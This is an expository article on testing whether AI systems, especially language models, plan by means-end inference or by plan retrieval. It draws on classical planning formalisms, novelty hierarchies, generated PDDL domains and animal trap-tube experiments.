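# Testing AI planning in newly generated worlds with unfamiliar rules

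## Planning problems and kinds of novelty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Examples include delivering parcels, moving a robot through a building and solving a block puzzle. Large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, now produce such plans too, but it is hard to tell how they arrive at a correct one. A model may have derived the plan from the goal and what each action does (means-end inference), or it may have recalled a plan for a similar-looking problem and adapted it (plan retrieval). *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, raised this doubt about earlier tests that used everyday common-sense tasks. One remedy is to test the system in a newly created world whose rules it cannot have encountered.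 Judging whether a world is new in this sense requires an exact account of what a planning world contains.

### The parts of a planning problem

The standard account comes from robotics. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem-solving program for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. Each action has a set of preconditions, a list of statements to add to the description of the world, and a list of statements to delete from it. All other facts carry over. This saved a great deal of work, because in an earlier system the programmer had to write explicit statements about everything an action left unchanged, such as that a box stays put when the robot moves.

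In the modern version, a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), add effects add(*a*) and delete effects del(*a*), each of them a set of facts. The action is legal in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the state

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A planning domain defines which facts can hold and which actions are available. An instance adds particular objects, an initial state and a goal, with the state and the goal each given as a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing all the goal facts, with each action legal in the state where it is taken. Researchers call such problems "classical" when the outcome of every action is certain.

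Blocksworld is the usual example. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. These are all the rules:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
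| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

Take three blocks. Blue sits on orange, and orange and red sit on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue. Four actions are enough:

| Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | blue on orange; orange and red on table; blue and red clear; hand empty |
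| Unstack blue from orange | holding blue; orange and red on table; orange and red clear |
| Put down blue | all three on table; all three clear; hand empty |
| Pick up orange | holding orange; blue and red on table; blue and red clear |
| Stack orange on blue | orange on blue; blue and red on table; orange and red clear; hand empty |

A solver can find this plan by working backwards. Only stacking puts one block on another, so the plan must stack orange on blue, and for that the hand must hold orange. The hand can pick up orange only if orange is clear, so it must first take blue off orange and let go of it. Nilsson and Fikes intended their program to search in much the same way. It would compute the difference between the current state and the goal, choose an action relevant to reducing that difference, and then try to reach a state in which the action was legal.

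The red block allows a second plan of the same length, in which the hand puts the blue block on the red one instead of on the table.

### PDDL, planners and validators

Researchers write these planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, using a domain file and a task file. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives a delivery example. The domain file defines trucks, packages, cities and actions such as driving between connected cities. The task file places one truck in Paris with a package on board and sets London as the destination. The same domain file can be used with any number of task files.

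A classical planner is a program that takes the two files and searches for a plan. Fast Downward, described in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), first converts the problem into a more convenient internal form. It then searches through possible states, using estimates of their distance from the goal to decide where to look next. This procedure does not depend on what the words in the files mean, so a planner treats "truck" and "xq7" alike.

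A validator, most commonly VAL, has a simpler job. It executes a proposed plan step by step and checks whether each action is legal and whether the final state satisfies the goal. Most instances have several correct plans, so comparing an answer with a single reference plan would reject some correct answers. In one Blocksworld example from PlanBench, the language model GPT-4 gave a six-step plan, while the planner's plan had four steps. The two extra steps were unnecessary but legal, so the answer counted as a success.

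### A ladder of novelty

"New" can mean many things here, so this section separates five grades of novelty, ordered roughly by how much of a known plan stops working.

Rung 1 is a new instance of a known domain. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. New tasks guard against a system that has memorised particular answers, but much less against one that has learned a recipe for the whole domain. Blocksworld has a well-known recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues often found Google's Gemini using it.

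Rung 2 keeps the rules but replaces the names, which is called obfuscation. In Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues include in PlanBench, picking up is called "attack", putting down is "succumb", unstacking is "feast" and stacking is "overcome". A clear block is a "province". The plan above becomes feast, succumb, attack, overcome, and is still correct. Another version uses random strings. These are all the same problem for a planner, but GPT-4's score fell from 206 to 26 out of 600 when the misleading words replaced the original names.

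Rung 3 combines known mechanics. *PDDLFuse* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2024) merges two existing domains, such as Blocksworld and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. It renames any facts and actions that the two have in common, then pools everything. Pooling alone adds little new difficulty, because if no action from one domain depends on or changes a fact from the other, a solver can handle the two halves separately with a known method for each. New difficulty arises when the halves interact, for instance if the hand can lift a block only when the robot is in the same room.

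On rung 4 the action rules themselves change. PDDLFuse also does this, adding or removing preconditions and effects in the pooled actions with probabilities that the user sets. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, likewise counts a changed precondition or effect as an "action novelty". The edit can be as small as deleting one effect. Suppose that putting a block on the table no longer makes it clear. In the three-block instance, the first plan now fails at its last step, because blue is on the table but not clear, and no later action can make it clear again. The plan that stacks blue on red still works, so the instance remains solvable in four steps. Such edits are attractive to a test designer because a system that recites the usual recipe will give a different answer from one that plans from the rules.

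Rung 5 is a new kind of dynamics. In all the worlds so far, the outcome of an action depends only on the present state. If a hand drops whatever it lifts on every third pick-up, the arrangement of the blocks no longer determines what an action will do, and the solver has to keep track of the past. The boundary with rung 4 is soft, because a designer can make the problem classical again by adding facts that record the history ("two pick-ups since the last drop"). The world is unfamiliar because the solver has to notice, or accept, that history matters. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines a language for worlds that depart from the classical form in other ways, including chance effects, continuous processes, events that no agent causes, and effects that create new objects.

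Their framework also formally defines the most important distinction on the ladder, between changes to a world's dynamics and changes to the process that generates its scenarios, meaning its starting states and its measure of performance. New instances change that process, while changed action rules and new dynamics change the world itself. Renaming changes neither in substance. An older scheme from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, has eight levels, which *NovPhy* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. It records which part of a world has changed, which is useful for coverage, but it gives little idea of whether an old plan still works, since a new object might be a fourth block that nobody needs to touch.

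Molineaux and colleagues also distinguish novelty relative to an agent's experience from novelty relative to another environment. They prefer the environmental notion because two agents with different histories never face the same novelty in the agent-relative sense, and so cannot be properly compared. Telling inference from retrieval, however, requires the agent-relative notion, because it depends on what the system has already seen. A designer can specify exactly how a new domain differs from Blocksworld, but comparing the two domain files does not show whether the model under test has met something equivalent elsewhere.

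### Procgen and the lowest rung

Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, already uses generated worlds. The best-known example is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A random seed determines each level. Levels differ in layout, appearance and the starting positions of the things in them, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023).

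The rules hardly differ between Procgen levels. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and it always moves up, down, left and right. In Heist, the generator moves the keys and locks around, but a key always opens the lock of its own colour. Two games come closer to changing the rules. Plunder changes which ships are enemies from level to level, though it shows the target colour in a corner of the screen. Bossfight varies a few constants, such as the boss's health, which changes how long a fight lasts but not how to win it. Procgen levels are therefore new instances of known domains and belong on rung 1.

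Even new levels of a familiar game were difficult for the agents of the time. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents overfitted badly to small sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In another experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. They became competent at the first several, but when the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. This is good evidence that an agent can achieve a respectable score by memorising trajectories. It doesn't show how an agent would cope with a different game, since each agent was tested on the game it had trained on. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of a 2020 competition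 also evaluated entries on four additional games that they had held back.

### Stated rules and discovered rules

A designer has to decide how new the rules should be and whether to reveal them to the agent. Rules at any level of novelty can be revealed or hidden. Valmeekam and colleagues note that a planner's model of the world can come from people who specify it or from the agent's own interaction with its surroundings.

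In a stated-rules test, the system receives the actions with their preconditions and effects and must return a plan. It doesn't need to explore, but it must read the rules correctly, keep track of the state over many steps and search for a sequence that works. PlanBench and the study by Corrêa and colleagues both work this way, but they use different kinds of examples. The PlanBench prompts for plan generation include a solved instance from the same domain. In the published Blocksworld sample, that solution is unstack, put down, pick up, stack, and the planner's solution to the test instance follows the same pattern with different colours. A system could therefore solve the test instance by retrieving the example solution and substituting the colours. Corrêa and colleagues prevented this by taking their two worked examples from other domains.

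In a discovered-rules test, the system has to find out what its actions do by trying them, and sometimes it has to work out the goal as well. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a strict version in which the new actions share nothing with those the agent knows, and their preconditions and effects are completely unknown. The logic of learning them is simple in a classical world where the agent can observe every fact. Facts that appear after an action are among its add effects, and facts that vanish are among its delete effects. If an action succeeds in two different states, its preconditions must be among the facts the two states share. A failure shows only that at least one precondition was missing. An efficient learner therefore has to choose its experiments, remember their results, and then plan.

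Experiments can also make an instance unsolvable. In the altered Blocksworld, once the hand puts a block on the table, nothing can move that block or go on top of it again, so a solver that has read the rules can keep the blue block off the table. A solver that has to discover the rule will probably do so by putting the blue block on the table, which leaves the instance with no solution. Unless the test allows a restart, the system then fails, and the test doesn't measure whether it could plan with what it learned.

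## What inference and plan retrieval each predict

A validator can confirm that a plan works but not how the system found it, because several quite different processes could produce the same correct plan. A test can distinguish two of these processes only if they lead to different plans, or at least different mistakes, at some level of novelty.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose a language model returns the correct four-step plan for the blue, orange and red blocks. The simplest explanation is whole-plan recall, in which the model has seen this instance before and repeats the answer. It may instead have recalled a template, which is a plan outline with gaps (take off whatever covers the block you need, put it aside, pick up the block, stack it). Template recall is much more flexible, because the model only has to match a new problem to an old one with the same structure and fill the gaps. The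 Blocksworld recipe of putting every block on the table before building the towers is a large template. Both kinds of recall are forms of plan retrieval.

Alternatively, training may have given the model a general procedure for making plans, which it applies to whatever rules it finds. One such procedure is search, in which the model works out where each legal action would lead, then does the same for the next actions, and stops when it reaches the goal. Another is subgoaling, which means working backwards from the goal, as in the three-block example. Finally, the model may be doing limited inference, which means running such a procedure with too little memory. It starts the plan correctly, then loses track of a block that has moved or stops searching too early.

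Here is what each hypothesis predicts when the rules are stated:

| What is new | Whole-plan recall | Template recall | General procedure | Limited inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Fails unless the system has seen this very instance | Succeeds where the outline fits | Succeeds | Succeeds on short plans, fails on long ones |
| Names | Fails | Succeeds if the system matches on structure, fails if it matches on words | Succeeds | Somewhat worse, if strange names are harder to keep track of |
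| Combination of mechanics | Fails | Succeeds if the halves are separate, fails if they interact | Succeeds | Worse, because there are more facts to track |
| Action rules | Returns an old plan or fails | Returns the old plan even where it no longer works | Changes the plan when the rules require it | Usually changes the plan, but makes slips |
| Kind of dynamics | Fails | Fails | Succeeds if the procedure can take account of history | Fails early, because the history adds to the load |

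When the system has to discover the rules, it may also plan well but from a mistaken idea of what its actions do.

Limited inference is the hardest of these to distinguish from retrieval, since both lead to many failures in unfamiliar worlds. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability 0.98, and one wrong step ruins the plan. It will solve 82% of ten-step problems, 36% of fifty-step problems and 13% of hundred-step problems, whether or not the world is new. Unfamiliar names might lower that probability slightly. A drop to 0.95 would cut success on twenty-step problems from 67% to 36%, even if the system never retrieved plans. GPT-4's much lower score on Mystery Blocksworld therefore shows that the names affected its performance, but not whether familiar names had helped it recall plans or keep track of the blocks.

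A system's mistakes can be more informative than its score. A system with limited memory should make mistakes at many different points, and more often in longer plans. A running list of the facts that currently hold should help it. A system that recalls a template should fail at the step where the changed rule breaks the old plan. In the altered Blocksworld, where a block put on the table is no longer clear, that is the last step of the usual plan.

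Even then, one instance is weak evidence, because a template that happens to put blue on red also works under the altered rules. A better test gives the system the same instances under both sets of rules and counts how often its plan changes. If it puts the blue block on the table 90% of the time under the original rules and 88% under the altered ones, it is ignoring the change, but if the rate falls to 5%, its plan depends on the rule.

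### How much a stored plan can cover

Recall of whole plans can explain success on the smallest problems. Three blocks can form only 13 different arrangements when the hand is empty, which gives 169 pairs of starting and goal arrangements. A model could easily have seen plans for all of them. With ten blocks there are about 59 million arrangements and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so a new problem has probably never appeared in writing.

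The numbers are far larger when the designer generates the rules too. Take a small world with 10 facts and 8 actions. For any given action, a fact either is or is not a precondition, and the action either adds it, deletes it or leaves it alone. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 possible roles. There are 80 pairs of a fact and an action, so the number of possible rule sets is

6⁸⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁶².

Many of these rule sets differ only in the names of their facts and actions. The facts can be renamed in 10! ways and the actions in 8! ways, so at most 10! × 8! ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ rule sets can be the same apart from names. Dividing by this number leaves at least 1.2 × 10⁵¹ rule sets that differ in more than names.

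This is a slight overcount because none of the six roles both adds and deletes a fact, so adding a fact that is already a precondition changes nothing. Only five of the roles differ in practice, which makes the lower bound about 5.7 × 10⁴⁴. Most of these worlds would be useless for a test because their actions are never legal or their goals are trivial, but even if only one in a billion billion were worth using, more than 10²⁶ would remain. No training set could contain plans for more than a tiny fraction of them, so a system that reliably solves non-trivial problems drawn at random from this space cannot be using a lookup table.

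This argument does not rule out template recall at all. However many rule sets there are, 8 actions can form only 8⁴ = 4,096 four-step sequences. These follow just 15 patterns if the names of the actions are ignored, such as four different actions, or a plan whose first and third actions are the same. A four-step plan also uses at most four of the eight actions, so it remains valid whatever the other four do. There are 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, ways to write the rules for those other four. One memorised template can therefore solve an enormous number of formally different worlds, provided the system can recognise which actions fit the template.

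A random generator can easily produce new worlds whose plans have a familiar structure. For example, a chain in which each action supplies the one fact that the next action needs has the same structure as fetching a key, opening a door and walking through it. A large space of possible worlds therefore rules out only the crudest form of retrieval, recalling a stored plan for the same world. To rule out templates as well, the steps of the plans have to fit together in an unfamiliar way.

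### Whether a learned procedure counts as inference

A sceptic might extend this objection to search. If the model learned to search during training, then passing the test only shows that it applied a familiar method. Whether this objection holds depends on what means-end reasoning is.

The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with his thoughts one morning. He needs a haircut, but the barber down the road will want to talk about philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, but it is a nice day for a walk, so he should put on a particular pair of shoes. He couldn't have reached that conclusion from any one of these facts alone. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, he defines means-end reasoning as a mechanism that combines separate pieces of general information (of the form "if A then B") and uses them to select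 behaviour. He contrasts it with an animal that shakes trees to get fruit and throws things at bears to repel them. When a bear is near and there is nothing to throw, the animal doesn't shake a tree for fruit to throw, because it can't combine the two pieces of information.

On this definition, a learned general procedure counts as means-end reasoning. Papineau requires that a creature be able to work out that an action will lead to a result, even if neither it nor its ancestors have ever experienced that action leading to that result. He doesn't require the mechanism to be new. A model that searches through newly stated rules meets this requirement. Papineau also accepts forms of reasoning that work in only one area, such as a rat's ability to find its way through a new maze. A procedure that cannot handle history-dependent rules would therefore still count in the worlds it can handle.

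But novel behaviour is easier to produce than this might suggest. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), Papineau claimed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before. He gives up this claim in *Human Minds*, partly because of Anthony Dickinson's experiments on rats. While hungry, the rats learned that a lever produced food pellets and a chain produced a sugar solution. When they were later thirsty, they preferred the chain, although no rat had ever quenched its thirst by pulling it. They did this only if they had once had the chance to drink the solution while thirsty, but that could have been in a quite different place.

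Dickinson thinks the rats combined two items of knowledge in a sentence-like form. Papineau agrees that they made an inference, but he thinks two acquired dispositions are enough to explain it. Thirst triggers a desire for the sugar solution, and that desire triggers chain-pulling.

A language model could produce a plan it had never seen by joining two familiar fragments of plans. Such a plan is better evidence of inference when the reusable fragments are short compared with the whole plan. In the extreme case, each fragment is a single action with its stated preconditions and effects, and joining fragments is subgoaling. Template recall and a general procedure therefore differ partly in degree.

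Ruth Millikan views reasoning differently. She writes that practical reasoning "is not like a proof but like a search for a proof", carried out largely by trial and error (quoted in Springle, *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*). Trying out routes in thought and discarding some of them is central to this account. A model that has learned to give the right plan immediately, without trying any alternatives, could satisfy Papineau's definition if its answer really combined the separate rules, but it would be a poor fit for Millikan's.

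Millikan also thinks that people do little planning by inference. *What's Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014) describes most everyday human activity as following known routes to familiar kinds of goals and filling in the details step by step, as in driving a car or getting dinner. This is close to template recall. A model that retrieves templates for ordinary tasks may plan no worse than a person would, and the two kinds of planning give different results only when the known routes stop working.

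For a test in an unfamiliar world, Papineau's account seems more useful, because a plan can show whether the system took account of the rules but not how many alternatives it considered first. A learned procedure should count as means-end inference if its plans change appropriately when the preconditions and effects of actions change. A fixed sequence of subgoals ("everything on the table first") fails this condition, even if it solves thousands of instances. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, describes a related ability of intentional agents to try various means to the same end. A planning test can check for this by keeping the start and the goal fixed, changing a rule so that the usual plan fails, and seeing whether the system finds another.

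The philosophical question of animal rationality remains open. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan says that she would have to think it through again, and that it would be important not to let it become a verbal issue. The condition above helps avoid this because an experimenter can check it without settling what "reasoning" means.

### The trap-tube experiments

Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar test for three decades. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli tested four monkeys that could already use a stick to push a reward out of a tube. The new tube had a hole with a small trap beneath it, and a monkey that inserted the stick at the wrong end pushed the reward into the trap. Over 140 trials each, three monkeys performed at chance and the fourth learned to get the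 reward.

The successful monkey might have understood what the trap did, or it might have learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the reward, a rule that always works if the trap is in the middle of the tube. Visalberghi and Limongelli therefore turned the tube upside down, so the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything. The monkey still avoided it. Daniel Povinelli reported the same behaviour in a chimpanzee in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), and took it as evidence that the chimpanzee did not understand how the trap worked.

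Moving the trap away from the middle is another way to test for the distance rule, because the farther end is then sometimes the wrong one. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two chimpanzees rose well above chance on the trap-tube while the others did not. A second experiment ruled out a distance rule for those two, and the researchers concluded that an understanding of cause and effect better explained their success.

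The inverted tube was a poor test. Silva, Page and Silva argued in 2005 that an animal that avoids a harmless trap isn't making a mistake, since it gets the reward from either end. The animal may know that the trap no longer works and still have no reason to change its habit. They also found that adult humans, who presumably understood gravity, tended to avoid the inverted trap. Even if the test were sound, the results would be mixed, because animals in other studies stopped avoiding the trap once it was harmless.

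The same flaw can easily get into a planning test. Removing a precondition, removing a delete effect or adding an add effect cannot make an old plan fail, as long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be present. After every step, the new state contains all the facts that the old state would have contained, so every later action remains legal. A system that ignores such a change will still pass validation. The designer must either score plan length, where the change creates a shortcut, or make a change that can break old plans, such as adding a precondition or removing an add effect.

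Later experiments penalized old habits in the same way. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks* (2006), Seed, Tebbich and colleagues gave eight rooks tubes with two traps, only one of which would catch the food. In one tube the harmless trap had a cover, so the food slid across it. In another it had no bottom, so the food fell through. Seven rooks learned to get the food. The last two tubes contained both harmless traps, but the surroundings were changed so that only one would release the food. When stoppers blocked the ends of the tube, the food had to fall through the bottomless trap. When the tube rested on a surface, the food had to slide across the covered one. A rook that had only learned to prefer the look of the harmless traps would have had no basis for choosing between them. One of the seven birds succeeded with both tubes.

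Taylor, Hunt and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows in *Do New Caledonian Crows Solve Physical Problems through Causal Reasoning?* (2009). Three solved the first two-trap tube and kept avoiding the trap after the researchers removed visual features the birds might have used as cues. They failed one variant, in which the tube had both a hole and a working trap. The same three crows then solved a problem with a trap in a table, which looked quite different but worked on the same principle. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows reasoned causally and by analogy.

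The transfer to the table is impressive, but it counts only against retrieval based on appearance, not against template recall. The table was a disguised variant of the tube, so a crow could solve it by recognising the common structure and reusing what it had learned. The rook that passed the last two tubes provides a better kind of evidence because the correct choice changed with the circumstances, although it was only one bird.

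Failed transfer is also hard to interpret. Several researchers had concluded that animals rely on what they can perceive and cannot reason about unobservable properties of objects, a view that Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) set out to re-examine in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*. Animals may also fail because it is hard to see how the apparatus works. *Fairly flexible* follows up Jacobson and Hopper's proposal that this made captive apes seem inflexible. The study gave 18 capuchins and five squirrel monkeys a clear tube in which removing rods let the reward drop, and found that capuchins and one squirrel monkey adjusted their behaviour. Similarly, a system that fails in a new planning domain may be able to plan but unable to understand the way the rules are written.

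Researchers have not resolved the dispute. Vonk (2020) suggests that they have become more willing to credit animals with higher-order thinking in the twenty years since Povinelli's book, though some still object. Shupe (2024) points out that even if some animals solve problems by something other than association, it may be premature to call their solutions insightful. In *More Rope Tricks*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that however many versions of a task researchers try, the results will never give strong grounds for crediting chimpanzees with higher-order reasoning about causes. The dispute persists because whenever an animal passes a new variant, a critic can propose a slightly more flexible rule about visible features that would have produced the same choice.

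This objection is weaker in a generated planning domain with stated rules. A tester can replace every name with a random string and change the preconditions and effects independently of everything else, thousands of times. A critic can still propose that the system follows a more flexible rule, but that rule could use only the preconditions and effects as cues. A rule that uses them to pick out working plans across enough different structures is a planning procedure.

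## Generating planning domains with stated rules

A designer can create a planning domain by sampling action rules at random, combining and altering existing domains, having a language model write one, or writing one by hand. These methods differ in how many domains they yield, how new the rules are, and how often the results are useful for testing. A useful instance can be solved, but only by working out how the actions affect each other. The automatic methods produce many instances that fail one of these conditions, so the designer has to filter the output.

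### Sampling rules at random

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a set of problem generators for training and testing language models. The planning generator creates the domain and the instance together. It generates objects, facts and actions, gives the actions random preconditions and effects, and sets a starting state and a goal. The names, such as "action_0" and "fluent_0" (a fluent is a fact that can change), have no everyday meaning. A single number controls the difficulty, including the length of the plan.

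Lacombe and colleagues believe their generator of planning data is the first to sample whole domains at random instead of using existing ones such as Blocksworld. Planning researchers had already sampled random sets of actions to test their planners, but those were not problems for language models to read. Random sampling is useful mainly because it provides a practically unlimited supply of different rule sets, and also because a random domain has no well-known method for solving it.

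However, the planning example printed in the paper is much too easy. Its only action has no preconditions, deletes nothing, and makes fluent_0 true of whichever object it is applied to. The goal is to make fluent_0 true of object_1 and object_2, so the solution is to apply the action to each of them, in either order. A system can find this solution by matching the goal to the action's only effect, and the prompt includes a hint that the reference solution has two actions. This may be one of the easier instances, but a designer would need to know how many others are like it.

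*Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (Rintanen, 2004) explains why random sampling so often produces bad instances. In its main experiments, each action has three random preconditions and two random effects, and the goal is to reverse the value of every fact. Preconditions and goals can require a fact to be false. Rintanen built on a 1996 study by Bylander, who had found that as the number of actions grows, such instances go from almost certainly unsolvable to almost certainly solvable. Very simple methods could deal with nearly all instances outside the region where this change happens.

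When there are few actions, instances are usually unsolvable because no action produces one of the goals. With 20 facts and 40 actions, for example, each action has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a given goal value, so the probability that none of the 40 produces it is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13. On average, 2.6 of the 20 goal values are out of reach, and about 95% of instances are unsolvable for this reason alone. Rintanen shows that the problem gets worse in larger worlds with the same ratio of actions to facts.

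Having many actions gives a solver too much choice. It can nearly always find a legal action that achieves two goal values at once, so the number of steps in the shortest plan approaches half the number of facts. In one series with 20 facts and nine times as many actions, the shortest plans averaged only 12 steps. Bylander found that a simple hill-climbing procedure that does no search is enough to solve such instances.

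For the planners Rintanen tested, the hardest instances generally had about two to three actions per fact. That range depends on how many preconditions and effects he gave each action, so a designer who uses other numbers would have to find the hard region again. Solvable instances were also scarce when there were few actions. Even with a sampler that avoided the most obvious failures, he had to test up to 50,000 candidates to collect a few hundred solvable ones.

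Later versions of Reasoning Core deal with part of this. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) write that many of their generators discard unsuitable candidates, and that capping how often certain features occur in a batch prevents degenerate sets. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, use exact search to find a shortest plan for each planning instance. According to the 2025 hint, the reference solution might not be the shortest. This change matters because a designer must know the length of the shortest plan to enforce a minimum plan length.

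### Fusing and mutating existing domains

PDDLFuse, which pools two existing domains and alters the result, starts from rules that people have written. Khandelwal and colleagues give the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Compare the names of the facts and actions in the two domains, and rename any in the second domain that also occur in the first.
2. Pool the objects and the facts.
3. For each action in either domain, decide at random whether to add preconditions, add effects, remove preconditions and remove effects. Each decision has its own probability. Another probability controls whether to negate an added fact, so that a precondition requires it to be false or an effect makes it false.
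4. Put the altered action into the new domain.
5. Create an instance with a chosen number of objects, execute a series of random legal actions from its starting state, and use some of the facts that hold at the end as the goal.
6. Check the domain and the instance with a parser.

In the main experiment, the probability was 0.5 for adding preconditions, 0.5 for adding effects, 0.3 for removing effects and 0.5 for negation. The paper gives no value for removing preconditions. The probability that an action has no preconditions added and no effects added or removed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175. Blocksworld and Gripper together have seven actions, so on average only about one keeps its original rules. The edits can make the two halves of the new domain interact, but many of them, such as removing a precondition, cannot invalidate a plan that worked under the original rules.

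Step 5 guarantees a solution, because the random actions themselves form a plan for the goal, but the problem may not be worth solving, since random actions often undo each other. In the three-block instance, blue starts on orange and red starts on the table. The first random action lifts either blue or red. The hand can then put blue in three places or red in two, including the place the block came from. The probability that two random actions restore the starting state is therefore ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½ = 5/12. The facts that become the goal may also have been true from the start. The length of the random series is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan.

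Khandelwal and colleagues also tested repeated fusion. They fused Blocksworld with Gripper to make ten domains at depth 1, then used the domains at each depth as the parents of those at the next. They gave two planners, Fast Downward and LPG, 200 seconds per instance. LPG starts with a candidate plan and improves it by local search.

| Depth | Fast Downward: solved | Fast Downward: path cost | LPG: solved | LPG: path cost |
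|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 12 | 8 of 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 of 10 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 | 5 of 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 9 | 4 of 10 | 7 |

Khandelwal and colleagues write that path costs rise with complexity, but their figures fall, from 15 to 9 for Fast Downward and to 7 for LPG. Part of the fall could be a selection effect, if the costs are averages over solved instances and the unsolved ones needed longer plans. That can't explain all of it, because Fast Downward's path cost dropped to 12 at depth 2, where it solved all ten instances. Added effects probably create shortcuts. Repeated fusion therefore seems to produce larger domains with shorter plans. These domains are harder to read but may require less foresight.

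LPG's drop from ten solved instances to four is not good evidence of harder planning either. In another series, with five objects and different probabilities, LPG solved two of five instances at depth 1 and none at depths 2 to 4, while Fast Downward solved every instance. A designer who measured difficulty with LPG alone would have greatly overestimated it.

### Domains written by language models or by hand

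A language model can write a domain that resembles a real situation, with a setting, sensible names and actions that belong together. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that most research has asked models to turn descriptions of existing domains into PDDL. This research shows how often models get the rules wrong. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, compared generated domains with correct versions. They averaged the percentage of plans from the correct domain that work in the generated one and the percentage of plans from the generated domain that work in the correct one. The two percentages help show what kind of mistake the model made. For example, if all plans from the correct domain work in the generated one, but many plans from the generated domain fail in the correct one, the generated rules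 are too permissive.

Without feedback, GPT-5 mini averaged 54% over eight domains and reached 100% in only 17 of 160 attempts. Even on Blocksworld, it reached 100% in four of 20 attempts. Feedback about the errors raised the average to as much as 72%, but no method produced more than 35 perfect domains. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that revises its PDDL over several rounds. The agent produced executable plans for 89.6% of the problems tested, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of this type.

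Such errors matter less to a designer who wants a new world rather than a copy of an old one, because any file the model writes can serve as the world if it passes the filters. But if the system under test reads a prose description that differs from the validator's PDDL file, the validator can reject a plan that is correct under the description. The safest approach is to generate the description from the file with a fixed template.

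Making sure a domain is new is harder. When a designer asks a language model for an original domain, the model may well return a delivery or stacking problem with different surface details. If the system under test was trained on similar text, it may have already learned the same problem.

Writing a domain by hand gives the designer full control over how the actions interact, but it is slow. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) added only two new domains to the six existing ones it used. Oswald and colleagues also designed some domains themselves, apparently including "bloxorz", "checkers" and "flow". These are the names of existing games, so a model could know the rules without having seen the domain files. A small set of hand-written domains loses its value once it is public and new models train on it. It is probably most useful as a starting point from which a program can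 make many variants.

### Filtering the output

A program can easily find most of the common defects in a generated domain. A designer can run the following checks on each candidate.

| Defect | Check |
|---|---|
| The goal already holds, or the plan is very short | Find a shortest plan by exact search and require a minimum length |
| No action adds a missing goal fact | Scan the add effects |
| Preconditions are circular | Ignore all delete effects, keep applying actions, and see whether every goal fact eventually appears |
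| The instance is unsolvable for some other reason | Search until there are no new states to explore |
| An action is never legal | Look for a reachable state that satisfies its preconditions |
| The solution doesn't need an action | Remove the action and see whether the shortest plan gets longer or disappears |
| The order of the steps doesn't matter | Shuffle the plan and validate it again |

Preconditions are circular when, for example, the only action that makes *x* true needs *y*, and the only action that makes *y* true needs *x*. Rintanen found that a simple scan of the effects does not filter out all such cases, particularly in larger worlds. He made them less common by giving every fact roughly the same number of actions that make it true and that make it false.

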